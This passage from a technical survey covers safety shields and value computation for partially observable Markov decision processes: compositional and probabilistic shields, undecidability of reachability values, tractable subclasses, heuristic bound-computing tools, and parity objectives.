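Computing a shield for a whole model soon takes too long. Sheng and colleagues could not compute one within an hour for three of their nine problems. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a sub-shield for each. Each part also includes the states one step outside it. In the model of that part, an agent that enters one of these outside states stays there.

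The full support can still be large, but each sub-shield handles only the support's states in its own part. In the 8 × 8 version of Obstacle, the division reduces the model from 65 states to 37, which lowers the maximum number of supports from about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 10¹¹. The agent may take an action only if every relevant sub-shield allows it.

Dividing the model into parts makes shields less permissive. An agent can enter a part from several places, so that part's sub-shield has to allow for more starting supports than may occur. A sub-shield may also reject a state from which the only safe route crosses a border and comes back. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which a robot should step back into the previous room and try again until it lands on a safe cell beyond the doorway. Their algorithm accepts the robot's current cell only if the previous room is winning, and the previous room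 only if the current cell is winning. It therefore accepts neither, although a shield for the whole model would accept both.

The sub-shields may also conflict. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that an agent that obeys all of them never enters a bad state, but not that it always has an allowed action. For example, the corridor without a sensor can be split into one part with cells 1 and 2 and another with cell 3. Each part has a safe policy, since the robot can play R until it leaves the left part or L until it leaves the right part. But after any two allowed moves from cell 2, the support is {1,2,3}. The left sub-shield then allows only R and the right one only L, so the robot has no allowed action. A shield for the whole corridor would have shown from the start that no policy is safe.

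The method reduced computing time. A shield for the 10 × 10 version of Obstacle took 55 seconds instead of 598, and one for an Evade problem with 10,368 states took 213 seconds instead of 1,510. The largest model with a reported size had 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that the undivided method could handle. This is well short of the hundredfold improvement announced in the paper.

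In a test on smaller problems, agents with sub-shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a whole-model shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

### When no action is allowed

One objection to all these shields is that they treat a one-in-a-million state like a likely one. Suppose the corridor's sensor is always right in cells 1 and 2, but reads "edge" in cell 3 one time in a million. If a robot that might be in any of the three cells sees "edge", its support becomes {1,3}, from which no action is safe. Working backwards from there shows that {2,3} and {3} are no longer winning either, so only {1} and {2} remain.

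A robot that knows it is in cell 3 therefore has no allowed action. But if it chooses L when it observes "interior" and R when it observes "edge", its chance of ever falling is about one in ten million.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports the same problem in practice. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow a runway's centre line using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The model has 16 states and 16 possible observations, but the network makes so many mistakes that no support is winning. With a support-based shield, 91% of simulated runs got stuck because the shield allowed no action, and none finished safely. In a version of Obstacle with 50 states and only three observations, 99% got stuck.

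If no support is winning, then no policy can guarantee safety, even one that uses exact beliefs. The problem is therefore the requirement of certainty, not the use of supports. An engineer can improve the sensors or accept some risk.

Better sensing helps a support-based shield only if it rules states out completely. Reducing the misreading rate in cell 3 from one in a million to one in a billion would not change which supports are winning, but eliminating the error would make all four winning again. In Evade, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and Carr and colleagues show a case in which it scans after the shield blocks two of its moves. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the observation almost identifies the state, and 98.5% of runs with the support-based shield finished safely.

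The other 1.5% failed, possibly because Scarbro and Mangal built this shield from estimated observation probabilities. If the estimate for a rare misreading was zero, the shield would have treated that misreading as impossible, as in the corridor model with a missing transition.

### Accepting a small risk

Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows some risk. It uses a list of the actions that would be safe in each state if the agent could observe the state, and allows an action if the belief assigns probability at least β to the states where that action is safe. In the original corridor, R is safe in cell 2 but not in cell 3. After n moves L, each followed by the reading "interior", cell 2 has probability 9n/(1 + 9n), so with β = 0.95 the shield allows R from the third reading onwards.

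The perception probabilities come from limited data, so Scarbro and Mangal give each one a confidence interval and apply the threshold to every belief that could result. Suppose state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and state 2 has the rest. The agent then receives an observation that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is between 0.54 and 0.87, so an action that is safe only in state 1 would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.6.

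Finding the exact set of possible beliefs is too slow, so the shield computes a somewhat larger set by linear programming. The table compares this shield with one that uses a single estimated belief and with the support-based shield. Each row covers 200 runs, and the two probabilistic shields use whichever of nine thresholds gave the fewest failures.

| Problem | Shield based on | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
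|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | support | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | support | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | set of beliefs | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

Both probabilistic shields let more runs finish, but also let more fail. The advantage of the shield that uses a set of beliefs may be partly luck on TaxiNet. Its best threshold was 0.90, and at the stricter 0.95 it failed in 34% of runs, almost as often as the single-belief shield did. The gap was clearer when Scarbro and Mangal chose the perception errors to cause as many failures as possible: the set-based shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. The set-based shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief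 shield, and was impractical for CartPole and their version of Refuel.

A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk, because small risks accumulate. If the intervals are correct and an action that is safe in the true state never leads out of the safe set, the shield keeps the agent safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ. For β = 0.95, this bound is 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100.

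Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that even when the agent can see the state, no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without changing at least one policy that already respects it. Suppose a process moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. With a risk limit of 0.5, a policy may take the fatal action in one state but not in both. The shield observes only the state the process reaches, not what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows both fatal actions, a policy that chooses the fatal action in each state fails with probability 1. If it blocks either, it changes a policy that respects the limit.

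Heck and colleagues instead build shields that start cautious and gradually allow more actions after particular histories, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields approach a point where allowing any further policy would break the limit, but they may have to store many histories. If the state were hidden, the agent would also have to compute the risks from its beliefs, so knowing which transitions are possible would no longer be enough.

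## Maximising the probability of reaching a goal

If no policy reaches the target almost surely, the agent can still try to maximise its probability of reaching it. No algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability in every POMDP. The difficulty comes from the probabilities in the belief, which the belief's support does not include.

### Waiting before committing

A device starts not ready. Each time the agent waits, an unready device becomes ready with probability 1/2, and a ready one stays ready. The agent sees nothing while it waits and can commit only once. If the device is ready when the agent commits, the agent reaches the target. Otherwise, it can never reach it.

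After n waits, the device is still not ready with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so committing at that point succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, because the device might still not be ready after any finite number of waits, and a policy that never commits cannot succeed.

The belief support is {not ready} at the start and {not ready, ready} after the first wait, and it stays the same with further waiting. A deterministic rule based on the support must therefore choose the same action at every step after the first wait. It either commits immediately after that wait, and succeeds half the time, or waits forever. An agent that randomises, committing with probability c at each step after the first wait, succeeds with probability 1/(1 + c), which is 99% for c = 0.01.

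Even so, the supports don't determine the value. Suppose waiting makes an unready device ready with probability 0.9 and a ready one unready with probability 0.1. After one or more waits, the device is ready with probability 0.9, so the value is 0.9. If we swap the two probabilities, the value falls to 0.1, although the table of supports stays the same.

*Revealing POMDPs* uses a harder version in which each success resets the device to "not ready" and the agent must succeed infinitely often. If the agent waits n + k times before its k-th attempt, its total risk of failure is at most the sum of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ over all k ≥ 1, which is 2⁻ⁿ. The value is again 1, but the waits have to keep getting longer. A finite-state controller can't keep lengthening them, so with probability 1 it eventually fails or stops committing. When the agent has to reach the target only once, finite memory is enough to get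 close to the value because, as Fijalkow and colleagues point out, the agent can follow a near-optimal policy for a large enough number of steps and then do anything.

### Why safety is different

As noted earlier, a safety objective with value 1 always has a policy that attains it, but an objective of reaching a target with value 1 may not. The policies "wait n times, then commit" show why. Each one matches the policy "wait forever" for the first n steps. As n grows, their success probabilities approach 1, but waiting forever succeeds with probability 0.

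The probability of staying safe can't drop in the limit of a sequence of policies, unlike the probability of reaching a goal, which can drop to zero. If the limit policy has some risk of entering a bad state, nearly all of that risk arises within a finite number of steps. Policies late enough in the sequence make the same choices over those steps, so they run nearly the same risk.

The two objectives also differ in which bounds an algorithm can compute. Let Rₙ be the best probability of reaching the target within n steps. An algorithm can compute Rₙ by examining finitely many histories, and Rₙ rises to the value as n grows, so if the value exceeds some threshold, a long enough search will confirm it. The winning supports closed the gap between the lower and upper bounds for safety, but no algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to the reachability value in every POMDP.

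### Storing a word in a belief

The undecidability proofs use probabilistic automata, which Rabin introduced in 1963. They are also called blind POMDPs because the agent observes nothing. The probability that an automaton accepts a word, or sequence of actions, is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after the last action. To turn acceptance into reaching a target, we can add a "stop" action that leads from accepting states to the target and from all other states to a dead end.

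The belief about a single hidden bit can encode a binary word of any length. Suppose that reading a digit d leaves the bit unchanged with probability 1/2 and sets it to d with probability 1/2. If the bit was 1 with probability x, it is now 1 with probability (x + d)/2. In binary, this inserts d directly after the point and shifts the earlier digits one place to the right. If x starts at 0, reading 1, 1, 0 gives 0.1, then 0.11, then 0.011. The support of the belief soon becomes {0, 1} and stays there, so it does not record the word.

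Automata can also do arithmetic with such numbers. Fijalkow's *Probabilistic Automata* describes one that reads two binary words separated by a marker and accepts with probability equal to the product of the numbers they represent.

We can see how this leads to undecidability from the Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve. Its input is a list of pairs of words, and the problem is to decide whether some non-empty sequence of these pairs, possibly with repetitions, gives the same word when we join the first members as when we join the second members. For example, with the pairs A = (1, 11) and B = (10, 0), the sequence AB works because both joined words are 110.

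In the corresponding POMDP, the agent has one action for each pair. A hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the process stores the first members of the pairs, as a number x, or the second members, as a number y. Both numbers start at 1/2, which ensures that different words give different numbers. When the agent stops, the process succeeds in the first case if the bit is 1 and in the second case if it is 0. The overall probability of success is

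z = x/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2

so z is exactly 1/2 when the two words match. To make a match the best possible outcome, we run two independent copies of this process and require the first to succeed and the second to fail. This happens with probability z(1 − z), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only for a match. In the example, the probability is 63/256 after A and 64/256 after AB. An algorithm that could tell whether any sequence reaches 1/4 would solve the Post correspondence problem.

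Rote constructs an automaton with just 7 states and 5 input symbols for which no algorithm can decide, from the starting distribution alone, whether some word meets the threshold.

### Amplifying a small advantage

This construction shows that exact thresholds are undecidable, but it leaves open whether an algorithm could estimate the value. An algorithm that only gives a rough estimate wouldn't need to distinguish a match from a near miss such as 63/256, which is very close to the threshold. To rule out estimation as well, we need a way to turn a tiny advantage into a large one.

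First we change the question from whether any word has a success probability of at least 1/4 to whether any word has one above 1/2. We add to the success probability a small bonus that shrinks with every action, faster than the smallest possible shortfall from 1/4 does. A word that reached 1/4 now exceeds it, and a word that fell short stays below it. We then mix in a fixed chance of success, which moves the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2.

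Now suppose that the agent knows a word w that succeeds with probability x. It plays a game made up of rounds:

1. A hidden coin toss assigns the round to a good side or a bad side.
2. The agent plays w a total of n times. On the good side, the round counts only if all n trials succeed. On the bad side, it counts only if all n fail.
3. The agent ends the round. If the round counts, the process moves to the target from the good side and to a dead end from the bad side. If it doesn't count, a new round begins.

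Each round leads to the target with probability xⁿ/2 and to the dead end with probability (1 − x)ⁿ/2. If the agent keeps playing, it reaches the target with probability

xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ)

For x = 0.51 and n = 100, the probability of reaching the target is about 98%, and it tends to 1 as n grows. If no word succeeds with probability above 1/2, then no round favours the target, and the agent reaches it with probability at most 1/2. The value of the game is therefore either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can always tell which. An estimate with an error below 1/4 would distinguish the two cases, so no algorithm can provide one for every POMDP.

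The amplification is slow. With x = 0.51 and n = 100, a round counts so rarely that the agent needs more than 10²⁹ rounds on average. This does not affect the result, because the value is defined without a time limit.

Gimbert and Oualhadj used this kind of amplification in 2010 to prove that it is undecidable whether the value is 1. Madani, Hanks and Condon had proved in 2003 that the value can't be approximated, building on work by Condon and Lipton on randomised verifiers with finite memory. The earlier thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 come from that work. An algorithm that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller error.

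*Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) proves that the value-1 problem remains undecidable even if only one transition in the automaton is random. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places the problem at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even a hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide it. The problem is at this level because the definition of value 1 has two nested quantifiers, requiring that for every margin ε > 0 some word succeeds with probability above 1 − ε.

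### Blind POMDPs that algorithms can handle

Researchers have looked for classes of automata that exclude the features these constructions rely on. *Probabilistic Automata of Bounded Ambiguity* (2022) studies automata in which the number of accepting runs per word is bounded. For each fixed bound, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value. The known undecidability proofs and the wait-and-commit example both need words with arbitrarily many accepting runs. In the example, the word with n waits followed by a commit has n accepting runs, one for each step at which the device might have become ready.

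The Markov monoid algorithm for the value-1 problem records which states each word can lead to, much as supports do, but adds an operation for repeating a word many times. This operation deletes states that the process eventually leaves for good. In the wait-and-commit example, one wait leads from "not ready" to either state, while many waits lead only to "ready". Committing then leads only to the target, so the algorithm correctly reports value 1.

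According to *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015), a positive answer from this algorithm always implies value 1, but a negative answer may be wrong. In the amplification game, for example, the algorithm can't distinguish x = 0.49 from x = 0.51 because its tables are the same for both. For leaktight automata, both answers are reliable, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

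### When each observation settles the next state

A more general restriction allows informative observations. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if, for every state q, action a and observation o, there is at most one state q′ with T(o, q′ | q, a) > 0. An agent that knows its current state can therefore always identify the next one from its action and the observation, even if the transition is random.

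The corridor is not posterior-deterministic, because the robot may be in cell 2 or cell 3 after it plays L from cell 3 and sees "interior". It would become so if the wheels reported whether each move had succeeded. The robot's only uncertainty would then be about where it started. The wait-and-commit example is not posterior-deterministic either, because waiting does not reveal whether the device has become ready.

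The class includes the Tiger problem, since the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. It also includes problems in which the agent sees everything except which of several models applies. One example is treating a patient who has one of several possible conditions, provided the condition never changes.

In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, each state has at most one successor after a given action and observation, so the number of states in the belief's support never increases. There may still be infinitely many reachable beliefs. In the Tiger problem, for example, every hint changes the probabilities while the support stays the same.

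Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any accuracy. Building the tree of all possible beliefs down to some depth gives bounds on this value. The lower bound is the probability of histories that have reached the target by that depth, and the upper bound adds the probability of all undecided histories. In the Tiger problem, the upper bound never falls, because the history stays undecided for as long as the agent keeps listening. The full algorithm adds three operations to handle such cases.

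### Learning while the support stays the same

The first two operations apply when the agent can keep its support within a fixed set of supports indefinitely. A support end component is a set of supports with some allowed actions at each. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can lead from any support in it to any other. In the Tiger problem, the support {tiger left, tiger right} and the action "listen" form a support end component.

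All supports in such a component have the same number of states. If one had fewer, the agent could never get back to a larger one. No observation inside the component can therefore rule out a state, although it may make one less likely. These components fall into two kinds, depending on whether any observation makes a state less likely.

In a distinguishing component, some states in the same support give different observation probabilities, either immediately or after further allowed actions. If the agent picks allowed actions at random for long enough, it can tell such states apart to any desired level of confidence short of certainty. The proof tracks the probability the agent assigns to each possible starting state. Each probability converges, and it can't converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1 while informative observations keep arriving.

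The learning costs the agent nothing in value, because among the states it can't tell apart, it can always return to an earlier arrangement. Let b|_C be the part of the belief b that lies in a class C of mutually indistinguishable states. Then

Val(b) = Σ_C Val(b|_C)

where the value of each part is weighted by its probability. The agent can do as well as if someone had told it which class it was in. The algorithm can therefore split the belief into these parts and analyse each separately. In the Tiger problem, each position of the tiger contributes 1/2, so the value is 1.

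In a non-distinguishing component, all the states in a support always give the same observation probabilities. Bayes' rule then leaves the probabilities unchanged and only moves them to different states. With n states, there are at most n! such arrangements, so the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs without leaving the component. Staying there teaches it nothing, and the algorithm only has to compare the possible ways out:

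Val(b) = max Val(b′, a)

Here b′ ranges over the beliefs the agent can reach inside the component, and a ranges over the actions that may lead out of it.

If the hints in the Tiger problem are right exactly half the time, the agent learns nothing by listening, so its best choice is to open either door, and the value is 1/2. If the hints are right 51% of the time, the value is 1. The supports are the same in both cases, and a slight error in measuring the accuracy of the hints can change the computed value from 1/2 to 1. In practice, the difference is smaller, because an agent with 51% accurate hints has to listen about 3,300 times on average to reach a 95% chance of opening the right door.

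### Discarding unlikely states

The third operation handles supports that could shrink at any moment but may never do so. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A test shows a warning half the time if the machine is faulty and never if it is sound. Running a sound machine reaches the target, and running a faulty one fails. Once the agent has seen a warning, it can try a repair that reaches the target with probability 0.6. The value is 1/2 + 0.6/2 = 0.8.

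As in the four-state chain, the probability of danger shrinks but never reaches zero. After k tests without a warning, the machine is faulty with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1), so the tree never ends. The algorithm therefore discards any state whose probability is below ε/(2n), where ε is the tolerance and n is the number of states in the POMDP. In this example, with four states and a tolerance of 0.01, it discards "faulty" after ten tests without a warning.

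Each discarded state changes the value by at most ε/(2n). Because supports never grow, the algorithm can discard at most n states along any branch, for a total error of at most ε/2. In a general POMDP, a discarded state could return to the support repeatedly, so the errors could keep adding up.

Together, the three operations guarantee that the bounds meet, but the algorithm runs in triply exponential time. For a model with four states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the proof guarantees sufficient accuracy only at a depth of about 3 × 10¹²⁸. The theorem shows that approximation is possible for this class, but a practical tool would have to stop well before that depth.

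### An occasional glimpse of the state

Another way to limit uncertainty is to let the agent learn its exact state from time to time. In a revealing POMDP (*Revealing POMDPs*), the agent has a positive probability at every step of learning which state it has just entered. An algorithm can then approximate the reachability value in exponential time, and an optimal policy always exists.

Suppose the device in the wait-and-commit example has a light that shows its true status with probability 0.1 after each wait. The agent can wait until the light shows "ready" and then commit, so it succeeds with probability 1, after about 11 waits on average. If the light worked only one time in a million, the agent would need about a million waits but would still succeed with probability 1.

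The proof uses actions that preserve the value, meaning that the expected value after the action equals the value before it. Every belief has at least one such action. Without the light, waiting always preserves the value and committing always reduces it, so an agent that takes only value-preserving actions waits forever. With the light, committing also preserves the value once the agent knows that the device is ready.

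In a revealing POMDP, an agent that picks value-preserving actions at random eventually learns that it has reached either the target or a state from which the target is out of reach. This happens within |S| + 2 steps with probability at least

δ² · (δ/|A|)^|S|

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the smallest positive probability in the model. The probability that the agent is still undecided therefore shrinks geometrically, and looking a finite number of steps ahead gives a good approximation. The algorithm then works backwards over a fine grid of beliefs and rounds each updated belief to the nearest grid point.

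This method is still theoretical. For a recognisable target, four states, two actions, δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, these bounds require about 440 million steps and a grid of roughly 10³³ beliefs.

### Heuristic search with two-sided bounds

Most practical POMDPs belong to neither class. A tool can still compute lower and upper bounds on the value that are always correct. But the bounds can't always meet, because that would give an approximation algorithm for every POMDP, which is impossible.

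*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm of this kind, HSVI-RP, which adapts search methods designed for discounted reward. If reaching the target earns a reward of 1, those methods systematically underestimate the probability of success. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy in the wait-and-commit example commits after four waits. It succeeds with probability 0.94, but its discounted reward is 0.76, while the true value is 1.

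Ho and colleagues tested how SARSOP, an existing method for discounted problems, performs as the discount factor approaches 1. The table gives SARSOP's lower and upper bounds, computed with a 15-minute time limit, for a grid navigation problem and a version of Refuel.

| Discount factor | Grid-av 20 | Refuel6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.155 to 0.212 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.38 | 0.39 |
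| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| HSVI-RP (no discounting) | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.672 |

With strong discounting, SARSOP's bounds are close together, but even the upper bound is far below the true probability. With almost no discounting, the search can get stuck in loops. No single discount factor in the table works well for both problems.

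Loops can also stop the upper bound from falling. Suppose an agent can return to the same belief by doing nothing, and the current upper bound for this belief is 1. The usual update takes the best value among the available actions, and doing nothing still appears to be worth 1, so the bound stays there. HSVI-RP periodically resets the upper bounds of the beliefs it has already explored to their lower bounds, keeping the upper bounds only at the edge of the explored region. It then recomputes the values from that edge, so the upper bound for a belief in a loop depends only on what the agent can reach by leaving the loop.

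Ho and colleagues prove that both bounds are always correct and that the lower bound converges to the value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. This condition excludes the wait-and-commit example, which has no optimal policy. The condition may be stronger than necessary, since exhaustive search to increasing depth gives a converging lower bound in every POMDP. The upper bound may not converge, because lowering it can require infinitely many beliefs.

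The next table compares HSVI-RP with SAYNT, which combines PAYNT's search for small controllers with Storm's exploration of beliefs and gives only a lower bound. Each tool ran for up to two hours.

| Problem | HSVI-RP bounds | Time (s) | SAYNT lower bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks12 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 5.6 |
| Grid-av 10 | 0.773 to 0.774 | 8 | 0.773 | 337 |
| Grid-av 20 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 | 0.667 | 1,986 |
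| Refuel8 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 | 0.445 | 91 |
| Refuel20 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 | 0.204 | 937 |
| Drone 4-1 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 | 0.890 | 427 |
| Drone 4-2 | 0.964 to 0.976 | 7,200 | 0.971 | 733 |

On the first four problems, HSVI-RP's bounds almost meet, so its policy must be close to optimal. SAYNT found equally good policies for three of them, but it can't prove that no better ones exist. On the two Drone problems, SAYNT found better policies than HSVI-RP in much less time.

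Because all these bounds are correct, a user can combine them. For Drone 4-1, SAYNT gives a lower bound of 0.890 and a separate tool gives an upper bound of 0.942, so the value lies between them. For Refuel20, no tool brought the upper bound below 0.999, so it is unknown whether a policy that succeeds a third of the time is close to optimal.

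## Allowing only finitely many violations

A single violation is enough to fail a safety objective, and further violations make no difference. If an agent has to run for a very long time, it may be enough that its violations eventually stop. This requirement is weaker than safety but harder to analyse. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy meets it with probability 1, and using belief supports to decide can produce both false positives and false negatives.

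### Events that recur and events that stop

A coBüchi objective requires the agent to visit a given set of bad states only finitely often, while a Büchi objective requires it to visit a given set of good states infinitely often.

Suppose that someone lifts the corridor robot out of the pit after every fall and puts it back in cell 2. If the robot has a sensor but starts in an unknown cell and gets its first reading only after its first move, it can't be sure of avoiding the pit on that move. After the first reading, its support is {1} or {2,3}, and it can avoid all further falls. It therefore meets the coBüchi objective but not the safety objective. Without the sensor, the robot can never bring its risk of falling close to zero, so it falls infinitely often with probability 1.

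If the robot can never leave the pit, as in the original corridor, the coBüchi objective is the same as safety. Likewise, a Büchi objective with absorbing targets is the same as reachability.

A parity objective combines such requirements by giving each state a number, its priority. In the convention of Belly and colleagues, a run is good if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Priorities 1 and 2 give a Büchi objective, where the run must visit priority-2 states infinitely often, while priorities 0 and 1 give a coBüchi objective, where it may visit priority-1 states only finitely often. Three priorities can describe an agent with a permanent task. If a delivery robot's deliveries have priority 2, its collisions priority 3 and everything else priority 1, the robot must keep making deliveries forever and collide only finitely many times.

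Chatterjee and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which the lowest recurring priority must be even. Subtracting every priority from a large enough even number converts one convention into the other. Parity objectives can express every ω-regular property, including everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system should behave over time.

### Making mistakes ever more rarely

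Belly and colleagues give an example in which the agent can succeed only by making its mistakes rarer and rarer. The example has five states: home, unready, ready, success and error. The agent recognises home, but it can't tell unready from ready or success from error.

From home, the process moves to unready or ready with probability 1/2 each. The agent can then wait or act. If it waits, the process returns home with probability 1/3. With the remaining probability, a ready process stays ready, while an unready one stays unready or becomes ready with probability 1/3 each. If the agent acts, a ready process moves to success and an unready one to error, and both then lead back home. Success has priority 2, error has priority 3 and the other states have priority 1, so the agent must succeed infinitely often and err only finitely often.

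After leaving home, the agent is unready with probability 1/2. Each wait that doesn't take it home halves this probability. After n consecutive signals that the process is away from home, the probability is 2⁻ⁿ.

The winning policy works in rounds. In round n, the agent waits until it has received n such signals in a row, and then acts. If the process returns home too early, the agent starts counting again. Every round ends with probability 1, and round n ends in an error with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected total number of errors is

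1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1

so the number of errors is finite with probability 1. There are infinitely many rounds, so the agent also succeeds infinitely often.

The agent has only about a 29% chance of never making an error, but after round 10 the chance of any further error is below 0.1%. This requires increasingly long rounds. The tenth takes about 150 steps on average, and the twentieth about 8,900.

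The risks shrink as they did when the agent had to commit repeatedly, but here a single mistake does not violate the objective, so the agent can meet it with probability 1.

### Why finite memory fails

No finite-state controller can win in this example, even if it randomises. The controller and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain. To succeed infinitely often, the controller must keep acting in some memory state that it reaches after leaving home. The signals that led it there are also possible if the process has been unready all along. From home, the chain therefore has a fixed positive probability of reaching the same memory state while unready and then making an error. Since it returns home infinitely often, it makes infinitely many errors.

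For example, a controller that always waits for 10 signals makes an error about once in 1,024 rounds, forever. In practice, the limit on memory matters less than one might conclude from the theorem. A controller could lengthen its waits until they reach 100 signals and then keep them there. It would still fail the objective, but it would err only about once in 10³⁰ rounds, each about 10¹⁸ steps long.

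### How the supports go wrong

The belief-support MDP is sound for an objective if a winning policy in it implies a winning policy in the POMDP, and complete if the converse holds. For parity objectives in general, it is neither sound nor complete.

To use the belief-support MDP for a parity objective, we must give each support a priority. Belly and colleagues use the highest priority among the support's states. In the example above, the reachable supports are {home} and {unready, ready}, both with priority 1, and {success, error}, with priority 3. These priorities are all odd, so every policy loses in the belief-support MDP, even though the POMDP has a winning policy. The supports show that an error is possible in every round, but not that it is becoming less likely.

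A process with two states, A and B, shows the opposite mistake. The process starts in A, may move to B at each step and can never leave B. The agent sees nothing and has to visit A infinitely often, so A has priority 2 and B has priority 1. The process reaches B with probability 1, so the agent can't win. But after the first step the support is always {A,B}, which has priority 2, so the belief-support MDP wrongly shows a win.

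Giving each support the lowest priority among its states instead wouldn't solve the problem. If A had priority 0 and B had priority 1, {A,B} would have priority 0, and the belief-support MDP would again show a win that the agent can't achieve.

Belly and colleagues also state that, with the highest-priority rule, the belief-support MDP is sound for coBüchi objectives in every POMDP. The four-state chain from the discussion of positive safety is a counterexample. Here state 3 has priority 0 and the other states have priority 1. The belief-support MDP reaches {3} with probability 1 and stays there, so it satisfies the objective. But the real process stays in state 2 forever with probability 1/2, which violates the objective. The proof assumes that the POMDP settles into the same supports as the belief-support MDP, which this chain doesn't do. The paper's main theorems do not depend on the claim.

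### One extra bit of memory

Belief supports can also fail when a very small controller is enough. Chatterjee and colleagues show this in their 2013 paper, using an example with six states that all look alike. The process starts in one of the six at random, and the agent must visit the bad states Y and Y′ only finitely often.

| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
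| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z | X or Z |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′ | X′ or Z′ |

Every state is a possible successor of some state under either action, so the support always contains all six. A policy that uses only the support must always play a, always play b, or choose between them with the same probabilities at every step. In all three cases, the process keeps returning to the bad states.

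Alternating a and b works. If the agent plays a in X and b in X′, the process goes back and forth between these two states forever. The same is true if it plays a in Z′ and b in Z. Each visit to a bad state has an even chance of moving the process into one of these safe cycles. The agent therefore visits bad states only 4/3 times on average, even though it never learns whether it has entered a safe cycle.

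When the agent had to reach a target, choosing at random among the allowed actions could replace the extra bit of memory, but here it would break the safe cycles. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version in which the agent sees every violation, and policies based on supports still fail.

### Which questions have algorithms

The table shows when an algorithm can decide whether a winning policy exists, if policies may use unlimited memory.

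| Objective | Winning with probability 1 | Winning with positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

Almost-sure Büchi reduces to almost-sure reachability, and a randomized policy based only on belief supports is enough. To satisfy a coBüchi objective with positive probability, Chatterjee and colleagues use the havens from positive safety. The agent again guesses that it has reached a haven, but it may now pass through bad states on the way.

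Baier, Größer and Bertrand proved that almost-sure coBüchi is undecidable, even if the agent sees nothing. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) outlines the proof. It starts from the undecidable problem of whether every infinite sequence of actions visits a given set of states infinitely often with positive probability. If a sequence does not, it visits the set only finitely often with probability 1. An algorithm for almost-sure coBüchi could determine whether such a sequence exists, which would decide the first problem.

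The difficulty disappears if the agent must win surely, on every possible run. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) lists sure winning as EXPTIME-complete for all parity objectives. The paper studies robust POMDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from known ranges at every step. Almost-sure Büchi stays EXPTIME-complete in this model if the adversary sees the true state. If the adversary also has only a partial view, decidability is an open problem.

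### Restricting policies to finite memory

Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) argue that a controller must have finite memory to be buildable. When the problems are restricted to finite-state controllers, all six in the table become EXPTIME-complete.

The main step is a bound on the memory a controller needs. If any finite-state controller wins in a POMDP with n states and d priorities, then one with at most 2^(3dn) memory states also wins. To prove this, Chatterjee and colleagues take an arbitrary winning controller and merge memory states that agree on which states are possible and on what can happen from them in the long run. The merged controller picks at random among the actions of the original memory states. The hard part is showing that these additional choices preserve the recurring behaviour that made the original controller win.

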